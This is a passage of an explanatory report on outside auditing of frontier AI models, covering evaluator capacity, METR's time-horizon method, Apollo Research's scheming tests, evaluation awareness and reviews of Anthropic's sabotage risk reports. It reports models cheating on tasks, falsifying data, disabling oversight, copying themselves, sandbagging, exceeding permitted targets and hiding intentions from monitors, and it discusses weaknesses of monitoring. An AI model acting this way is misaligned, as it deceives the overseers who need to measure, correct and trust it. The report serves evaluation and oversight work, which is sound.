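The theft of METR's key gives an idea of what its free tokens are worth. The attackers used about $600,000 worth in three weeks, and at first this didn't stand out from METR's own use. A year at that rate would cost about $10.4 million. METR's whole operating budget in 2025 was $8.2 million, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a charity database. An evaluator of that size could hardly do heavy testing at full price. Free computing power creates a conflict of interest, and the company can also ration it. The access agreement should state how much the evaluator will get, so the company can't cut the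 supply when a test turns up something awkward.

METR has less trouble raising money. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.6 million, well above its operating budget, and Barnes said in August that it had been able to raise what it needed. It probably spends much more now, since 35 salaries at the bottom of its advertised range would come to $10 million. Apollo Research had a harder time as a nonprofit. In December 2024, it was still looking for donors who would make recurring commitments of at least $1 million, and its leaders spent a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). It has since also raised money from investors, which creates conflicts of interest.

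### Tests that the newest models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Evaluators then have to build a harder test, which takes staff time that could go to auditing.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on Apollo Research's tests of whether a model could sabotage AI research. In October, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon nearly saturated the sabotage tests and beat the human scores, which made Apollo Research less confident that it knew the limits of the model's abilities. Companies' own tests have the same problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic based its conclusion about the model's abilities mainly on a survey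 of 16 of its staff.

Harder tests are expensive partly because evaluators often need to know how long a task takes a person. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks and pays three experts to attempt each one. If each task takes an hour, the experts work 150 hours. If each takes a month, or 160 working hours, the total is 24,000 hours, about 12 years of full-time work for one person. These numbers are invented, but by spring 2026 agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. METR's progress report describes these results on MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

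New tests also soon become too easy. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, a test whose longest tasks are four times as long as those today's models can complete would be too easy in about 14 months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

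A test can fail in other ways before it is saturated. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. Someone has to check suspicious runs and decide what counts as cheating, so a test that once produced a score almost automatically now also requires skilled staff time.

### An illustrative estimate of capacity

Apollo Research's pilot uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. If an organisation with 35 staff assigned half of them full-time to postings of this kind, it could form two complete teams of six. Each team could do three postings a year, for a total of six. The 17.5 people assigned would supply 210 person-months a year, which would be enough for 8.75 postings if complete teams were not needed.

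Now suppose that five companies each need an audit in four risk areas, twice a year. This makes 40 postings, or 960 person-months. Using the more generous figure of 8.75, the work would take 4.6 organisations of 35 people, or 160 staff in all. The calculation is:

organisations needed = (companies × risk areas × rounds per year × person-months per posting) / (12 × staff × share of staff on postings)

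Doubling any number on the top line doubles the answer, so the assumption with the widest plausible range matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower need | Higher need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per posting | Six people for four months | One person for three weeks: 0.1 organisations | Six people all year round: 6.9 |
| Risk areas | Four | One: 1.1 | Six: 6.9 |
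| Rounds per year | Two | One: 2.3 | Four: 9.1 |
| Share of staff on postings | Half | Three-quarters: 3.0 | A quarter: 9.1 |
| Companies | Five | Three: 2.7 | Eight: 7.3 |

The number of auditors needed depends most, by far, on the work each posting takes. It varies about fiftyfold between the lowest and highest amounts of work, compared with sixfold for the number of risk areas. Both amounts come from METR's postings at Anthropic, where one person tested the company's monitors in three weeks and six people now work indefinitely. The short test covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, so 40 tests like it would leave most of each company unexamined. Nobody yet knows how much work it takes to check a whole risk area well, so any estimate of how many auditors the world needs is very uncertain.

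The estimate also treats auditors as interchangeable, so the shortage in some specialities could be worse than the total suggests.

Money would be a smaller obstacle. If all 160 people earned the top salary in METR's advertisement, their salaries would total about $80 million a year. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest more than twice that in their partnership, at least $200 million a year on average.

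### Whether people or access are the tighter limit

AI companies and evaluators have disagreed about what holds audits back. In a 2024 online discussion, an Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no outside organisation that could perform a strong audit of Anthropic. He therefore thought it unfair to blame the company for not commissioning one, and pointed out that the company was funding new evaluators.

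METR staff replied that this was misleading. They admitted that METR was short of people and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice. But they considered the companies' reluctance to share access and information a bigger obstacle, especially for work that needs few people, such as reviewing a company's safety policy, going through a checklist of good testing practice, or placing one METR employee inside the company to observe.

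The events of 2026 mostly support METR's side of this argument. Once Anthropic let one METR employee in, that person found serious weaknesses in its monitoring within three weeks, without METR first having to become a large organisation. The Anthropic employee was right that no evaluator could have audited the whole company, but a company can allow a useful partial audit before anyone is able to do a complete one.

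At OpenAI, access still seems to be the tighter limit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has six people ready to work there but says OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so. Sending six more people under the same terms would help very little. Access also limited the testing of Astra to three days, since OpenAI controlled when it could begin.

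At Anthropic, where METR now has employee-like access, a shortage of skilled people probably limits its work more than access does. If four more companies offered the same terms, METR would need 30 people, nearly its entire staff, to put a team of six in each of the five, and it would still cover only its own speciality. Evaluators may need years to train senior staff, but a company can widen access within days, so it makes sense to start training now, even though some companies are not yet willing to let evaluators in.

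METR also said in its 2024 reply that if a company did its part but METR lacked the staff for an evaluation, METR would want to say publicly that the gap was its own responsibility. Every audit agreement could require a public statement of whether the company refused access or the evaluator lacked time, so that neither could blame the other for its own failure.

### Ways to get more auditing done

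Training programmes can bring in more junior evaluators fairly quickly, but MATS Research's interviews suggest that there are too few senior people to supervise them. MATS proposes giving trainees access to production codebases, the software that organisations actually use. This would be useful for auditing because a newcomer who has only worked with small research models may not recognise a fault in a real training run. AI companies would have to cooperate, and trainees might take jobs with them.

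Accreditation could help someone commissioning an audit to judge an unfamiliar firm, which might spread work beyond the few well-known organisations. It would not itself add auditors, and a strict scheme could worsen the shortage at first by excluding people who learned the work informally, as most of today's evaluators did. Accreditation would also have to test practical skill and be followed by checks on auditors' work, since certification alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

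In a consortium, several evaluators divide up an audit by speciality. For instance, METR could study loss of control while SecureBio examined biological risks, so neither would need to hire experts in the other's field. They could also share tools such as Hawk, METR's software for running very large numbers of tests, which METR has released for anyone to use and at least one government unit has adopted. But a consortium adds capacity only if its members bring their own people. Adding evaluators doesn't increase the number of experts if they keep hiring from one another.

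Large consultancies can add people faster than anyone else. They already employ specialists in security, records and corporate procedures who could check whether a company followed its release process or which people had access to its model weights. Fewer of their staff are likely to know how a reward in training might teach a model to deceive. Consultancies could take over the procedural work, leaving METR or Apollo Research free to study the models. This division would also limit the harm from a consultancy's commercial interests, because another auditor could re-check its procedural findings.

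AI tools can take over some of the reading and programming. Transluce's tool Docent, which analyses how agents behave, can help when an evaluator has more transcripts than people could read. If such tools cut the work of a posting by a third, from 24 person-months to 16, the 40 postings in the estimate would take three organisations instead of 4.6.

The savings would probably be uneven. In its study of agents from early 2026, METR found that they were good at large software projects whose results are easy to verify, but much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. Newer models are more capable, but an auditor looking for deception depends on these weaker skills. MATS Research found that automation was raising the standard for human researchers, which makes the shortage of senior people worse. Using a company's own model to audit that company is also risky, because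 the model might overlook faults in a transcript that it has itself. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using another developer's model and by having people read a random sample of the transcripts classified as harmless.

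## Testing the models: METR's and Apollo Research's methods

To sabotage its developer, a model would need both the capability and the inclination. METR mostly tests capability, while Apollo Research concentrates on inclination, particularly whether a model would deceive the people in charge of it. Either kind of test can reassure an auditor, because a model that fails at every long project is unlikely to complete a secret one, and a very capable model is less worrying if it stays honest when deception would help it reach its goal.

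### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. A reader can't tell from a score of 70% on a coding test how big a job the model can handle. The time horizon measures the size of a job by how long a human expert would need to do it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 16 hours.

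METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear test of success that a program can apply. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could work on them in parallel.
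2. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. It then starts six independent runs on every task, or about 1,000 runs in total.
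4. A program scores each run. AI models, keyword searches and staff look for runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR normally counts cheating as failure.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time for the task.

The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, considerably longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

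The curve has this formula, where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the slope:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and *b* that best match the runs. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The logarithms have base 2, so *b* sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. With a horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.7, the formula gives these predictions:

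| Human time for the task | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by *b*, which is 0.7, gives 1.98. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.98 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 4 hours.

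The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation suggests that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean 16 hours of dependable work.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is often wider than in this example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* finds that the 80% horizon of recent models is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. It cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. These figures imply a slope of about 0.46.

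A model's chance of success varies from task to task, even when the tasks are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How firm the numbers are

Any mistake in the human times carries over into the horizon. METR believes its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. METR compares these workers to new employees or freelancers.

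METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which creates a bias in the opposite direction by making hard tasks look quicker than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

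The estimated speed of progress is more reliable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. An error that grows with task length could change it. For instance, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

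Time horizon estimates also depend on the assumed relationship between human completion time and difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a March note on its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% ones.

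Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the period measured. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time since 2019 of about 196 days, almost the same as before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a report on METR's November update, gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon would grow 3.6-fold in a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one. An auditor who uses the trend to predict the next model's horizon should say which rate they used.

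### When a model outgrows the tasks

The table shows how METR's published 50% horizons have grown, with 95% intervals in brackets for some models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the two Opus models, and Faisal, citing The Information, gives the figure for Astra.

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours |
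| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40), with cheating counted as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026, new tasks) | About a working week |

The intervals are wide because the tasks had become too easy for the models. According to METR (2026), most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Cotra adds that METR often had to guess how long the longest ones would take people. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

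Ten long tasks can be too few to tell apart models with very different time horizons. Suppose the longest available tasks are ten that each take a person eight hours, and the slope is again 0.7. A model with a horizon of 8.5 hours would pass about five of them on average, one with 16 hours about seven, and one with 55 hours about nine. But the model with the 16-hour horizon would, by chance, pass five or fewer about one time in five, and nine or more about one time in ten.

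This matters most when a company argues that its model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. That argument needs an upper limit on the model's abilities, and a test that has become too easy for the model can't provide one. The interval for Mythos Preview is good evidence that the model could often do a day's work, but it can't rule out that the model could also do a week's.

METR ran into this problem again with Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) looked for a quick upper limit by giving the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. It still concluded, based partly on the general trend and a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects. METR had also seen the model make poor choices about what to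 measure and which information to prioritise during an open-ended research task.

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon even harder to measure. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. When METR excluded the cheating runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

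Each of the three treatments measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have, though finding the flaw took skill of another kind. Discarding the runs removes the longest tasks, which METR needed most. The problem extends beyond Sol. Metavert reports that reviewers for the *Frontier Risk Report* rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

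METR ended up judging Sol largely from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol was also below the lower "High" threshold. METR's conclusion is compatible with this claim but doesn't confirm it.

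In November, METR added much longer tasks, which lets it measure stronger models. But most of the human completion times are now estimates, so "about a working week" is a rougher figure than GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Much real work has neither, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the result as a whole.

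The November update tries to address some of this. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve.

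Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their internal work. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

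Naam compared the internal data with extrapolations, not with METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But there is clearly a gap, because OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones. How much this gap should reassure an auditor depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks, because the attacker can tell at once whether it worked. But secretly steering a company's research over several months requires the kind of judgement that models still lack.

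### How Apollo Research tests for scheming

A scheming test gives a model a goal, a reason to deceive someone, and a chance to do it. Suppose an agent's job is to keep a delivery fleet's costs down. While reading files, it learns that managers will replace it if costs exceed a limit. The costs have just exceeded the limit, and the agent can edit the spreadsheet that the managers use. A scheming agent might change the figures instead of reporting the overrun.

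The evaluators then read the record of the agent's actions and its chain of thought. The record shows whether the figures changed, and the chain of thought may show whether the change was deliberate or a slip. Evaluators can also ask the agent afterwards what it did. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises tests in which OpenAI's o1 had opportunities to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere, manipulate data, and deny all this later.

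Such tests can measure whether a model can scheme or how readily it does so. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, Apollo Research's study of December 2024, mainly tested ability. Apollo strongly nudged six models to pursue their goals, and five of them schemed, as Voronoi notes. The result showed that models could work out a deceptive plan from what they read during a task, but not how often they would do so without the nudge.

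Apollo's September 2025 study with OpenAI came closer to measuring models' inclination to scheme. The researchers used covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, as a stand-in for scheming. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they ran dozens of scenarios and found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

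They also tested a training method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The training reduced covert actions significantly but did not eliminate them. The models had become better at recognising the scenarios as tests, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

The UK AI Security Institute runs similar tests in a simulated frontier AI company, which is closer to the setting that worries people most. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants there and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. A company planning to use a model for its own research would learn more from this than from a test scenario about delivery vans.

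### Results from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research has published short findings on most of the models it has tested for developers. The table gives a selection.

| Date | Model | Apollo Research's finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, early version | More strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version from training | Deliberate underperformance and strong evaluation awareness |
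| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | It declined to give a formal assessment |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Low rates of covert deception, underperformance and sabotage, similar to two earlier models |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it was compared with |

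The finding on Sol compares it with other models and gives little information about how often Sol misbehaves. Sol often falsified data labels in the tests that Apollo Research later used on Astra, but a model can do that and still be no more likely than its predecessors to cause a catastrophe.

A long series of comparisons can also hide a slow decline. If each of four new models were 20% more deceptive than the last, no single increase might look substantial, but the rate of deception would have doubled by the fourth. Apollo Research reduces this risk by comparing new models with several older ones. Always including one fixed model from a few years back would reduce it further.

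Astra almost never falsified labels in the same tests. OpenAI got a similar result from a test it built for *GPT-6 Astra*. The test, based on the Hugging Face incident, measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

The improvement looks smaller on ordinary work. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The two tests measure different things, so the results don't conflict, but auditors should be cautious about the purpose-built test because the problem vanished there and only halved in everyday tasks. Astra may have been better than Sol at recognising that test, or its training may have covered that situation particularly well.

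### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If an evaluator does it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. The model may lack a tool it needs, reach its text limit before finishing, or misunderstand how to submit an answer.

The software used to run a model during a test can greatly change its score. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports two scores for Astra on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard software, even at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% with an adapter for the developer's own system. If a safety policy had set a danger threshold at 80%, the choice of software alone would have determined whether the model crossed it.

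OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% figure. A company has more reason to draw out a model's best performance when advertising it than when a high score would oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. An auditor can check for this simply by comparing the setup used for the safety tests with the setup used for the advertised scores.

METR does its elicitation on a small set of practice tasks, where it picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the full measurement on a separate, larger set. If METR adjusted the setup on the measurement tasks, the scaffold might suit those tasks unusually well, which would overstate the horizon.

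Better tools don't help if a model underperforms on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. For GPT-5, METR used AI software to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. This was reasonable evidence in 2025, but it relied on the model writing down its intentions and on OpenAI answering correctly. Astra has since underperformed when prompted to, without the monitors noticing.

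### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It most directly threatens tests of inclination, because a model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

Evaluators usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the drop is not necessarily good news. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests or less inclined to mention them.

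Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognises tests. A model that recognises 64% of tests but mentions it in only a quarter of those cases would score 16%, while one that recognises 43% and always mentions it would score 43% and wrongly appear more aware. To separate recognising a test from mentioning it, Souly and colleagues examined both whether models distinguish tests from real use on their own and whether they are able to.

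Models can also do a good deal of thinking without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon without a chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15–40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. A person would probably need less than 15 minutes to notice that a scenario looks staged, so Astra may be able to notice this without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

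This makes a model's good behaviour hard to interpret. In its June evaluation of Sol, METR took some comfort from the model's fairly open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, as Astra did a few months later, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR drew separate conclusions about the models and about OpenAI's monitoring, so it could consistently find some reassurance in Sol's misbehaviour while remaining wary of Astra's good behaviour. Sol's misbehaviour reflected badly on Sol but well on OpenAI's monitoring. Astra's good behaviour would be reassuring if the auditor could show that training had made the model more honest and not just better at hiding misbehaviour. No test of a finished model can show that, and METR says that checking it requires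 deep access to the company's internal systems.

Evaluators can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on who the user appears to be. Transluce's August 2026 study found that models were more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. Because the study changed only the apparent user, the researchers could attribute the difference to that change even if the model never mentioned a test.

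The small average effect is mildly reassuring about ordinary tests. But an average can hide a large change in a few situations, and a scheming model would have the most reason to change its behaviour in the rare cases where it could gain something important through deception. The study also measured caution and critical reasoning, and a model can be more cautious with an expert without intending to deceive anyone.

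Apollo Research could apply the same design to scheming tests by running each scenario in several versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If covert actions became more common as the scenario became more realistic, the rate in the original test would be too low. If the rate stayed the same, Apollo could trust it more, though the model might still have recognized even the most realistic version as a test.

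## Checking the company's own safety argument

A company can run every test correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about its model. If a model never cheated in 500 tests, the company might conclude that it never cheats on real tasks, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Companies set out this reasoning in their risk reports, so someone has to check it as well as the tests. METR has done this for Anthropic since 2025 by questioning the company's own argument. Apollo Research would instead start from a fixed set of claims that every developer should be able to defend.

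### How to review a risk report

The fullest public record of the procedure is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It comes down to five steps:

1. The reviewer gets the unredacted report, because the public text can differ from the private one, as it did for Anthropic's report of August 2026.
2. The reviewer breaks the report into claims that could be true or false independently of each other. METR rated 16 claims in the 2025 report.
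3. The reviewer asks for the evidence behind each claim, including internal documents and answers from staff.
4. The reviewer judges whether the evidence is clear and reasonably complete and, as a separate question, whether the reasoning supports the claim.
5. The reviewer states each disagreement and how much it matters. METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, and critical if it probably affects the main conclusion.

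METR also says whether it believes each claim, using evidence from any source. It can therefore agree with a conclusion even if the company has argued for it badly.

METR sends the company an assurance checklist to find out what a report leaves out. The checklist sets out assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on, and the company says whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. One assumption in 2025 was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that training had never directly penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

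### The pilot report on sabotage, October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. The report was written as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its safety policy.

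The report covers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself outside the company. Anthropic made three general arguments against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

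METR began its official review on 20 August and published it about ten weeks later. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had observed when testing an early version of the model.

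The checklist led to the most important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake, which came from miscommunication inside the company, mattered because such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

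METR's main disagreement was about the same weakness. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could have hidden a deceptive motive only by working out a strategy without writing anything down, which seemed beyond its abilities. METR replied that the model might not need a strategy, because training could have made it a habit not to mention a misaligned goal, or to recognise a test without comment. Anthropic's good results on alignment tests were therefore weaker evidence than the company thought. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

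Several smaller objections show what a reviewer can find by reading closely:

- Anthropic counted the model's vulnerability to tricks that bypass its safeguards as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely any evidence, since a model can be both gullible and capable.
- Anthropic cited exercises in which auditors had found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR pointed out that the flaw was broad and easy to trigger, so finding it said little about whether auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.
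- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too weak for certain kinds of sabotage, but for some of them it had not explained how it judged the difficulty. Poisoning training data might be easy at a company that takes no precautions.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, but some of the remaining issues were new, so the drop is an imperfect measure of its progress. METR agreed that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, has also advised METR, which is a reason to judge the review more by its detailed objections than by its overall verdict.

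### The Claude Opus 4.6 report, March 2026

For its next review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report on Opus 4.6, along with a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR added evidence of its own, including a time-horizon measurement and preliminary results from several unreleased tests.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it could have missed other cases too.

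METR also considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but reviewers don't have it before a release. It is also weaker evidence against covert sabotage than against obvious failures, because a competent saboteur would avoid detection.

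METR published separate reviews of the original report and Anthropic's revision, and it recommends reading the review of the original. In 2025 METR had published only its review of the final text, so readers learned how many issues it had raised earlier but not what all of them were. A reviewer who suggests improvements and then assesses the improved version is partly judging their own work. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how good the company's argument was before the reviewer suggested improvements.

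### The staff survey, May 2026

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The weak point in Anthropic's safety argument was its survey of 16 of its staff. METR thought the cited results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey was poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

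A sample of 16 people can establish little. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of its staff could plausibly have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 would miss a group that size about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty but would not help if most employees misjudged the model in the same way.

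Coarse answer options can hide what the survey is meant to detect. An employee who thinks a model has doubled the speed of research but can't replace a colleague would have to answer "no" to a question about replacement. METR similarly criticized the whole argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before completely automating it. That acceleration could also contribute to the danger.

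Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In the example, leaving it out would only raise the figure from 17% to 18%. But the error favoured the company, and someone who skips a question may be less sure than the colleagues who said no.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would not have known that the company had failed to make its case. Anyone deciding on release day whether to use the model would have had the inadequate argument without the later evidence.

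METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options. It also recommended other evidence that would give earlier warning. Anthropic drafted changes to the section, and METR published an updated review that anticipated them.

### Why a review depends on honest answers

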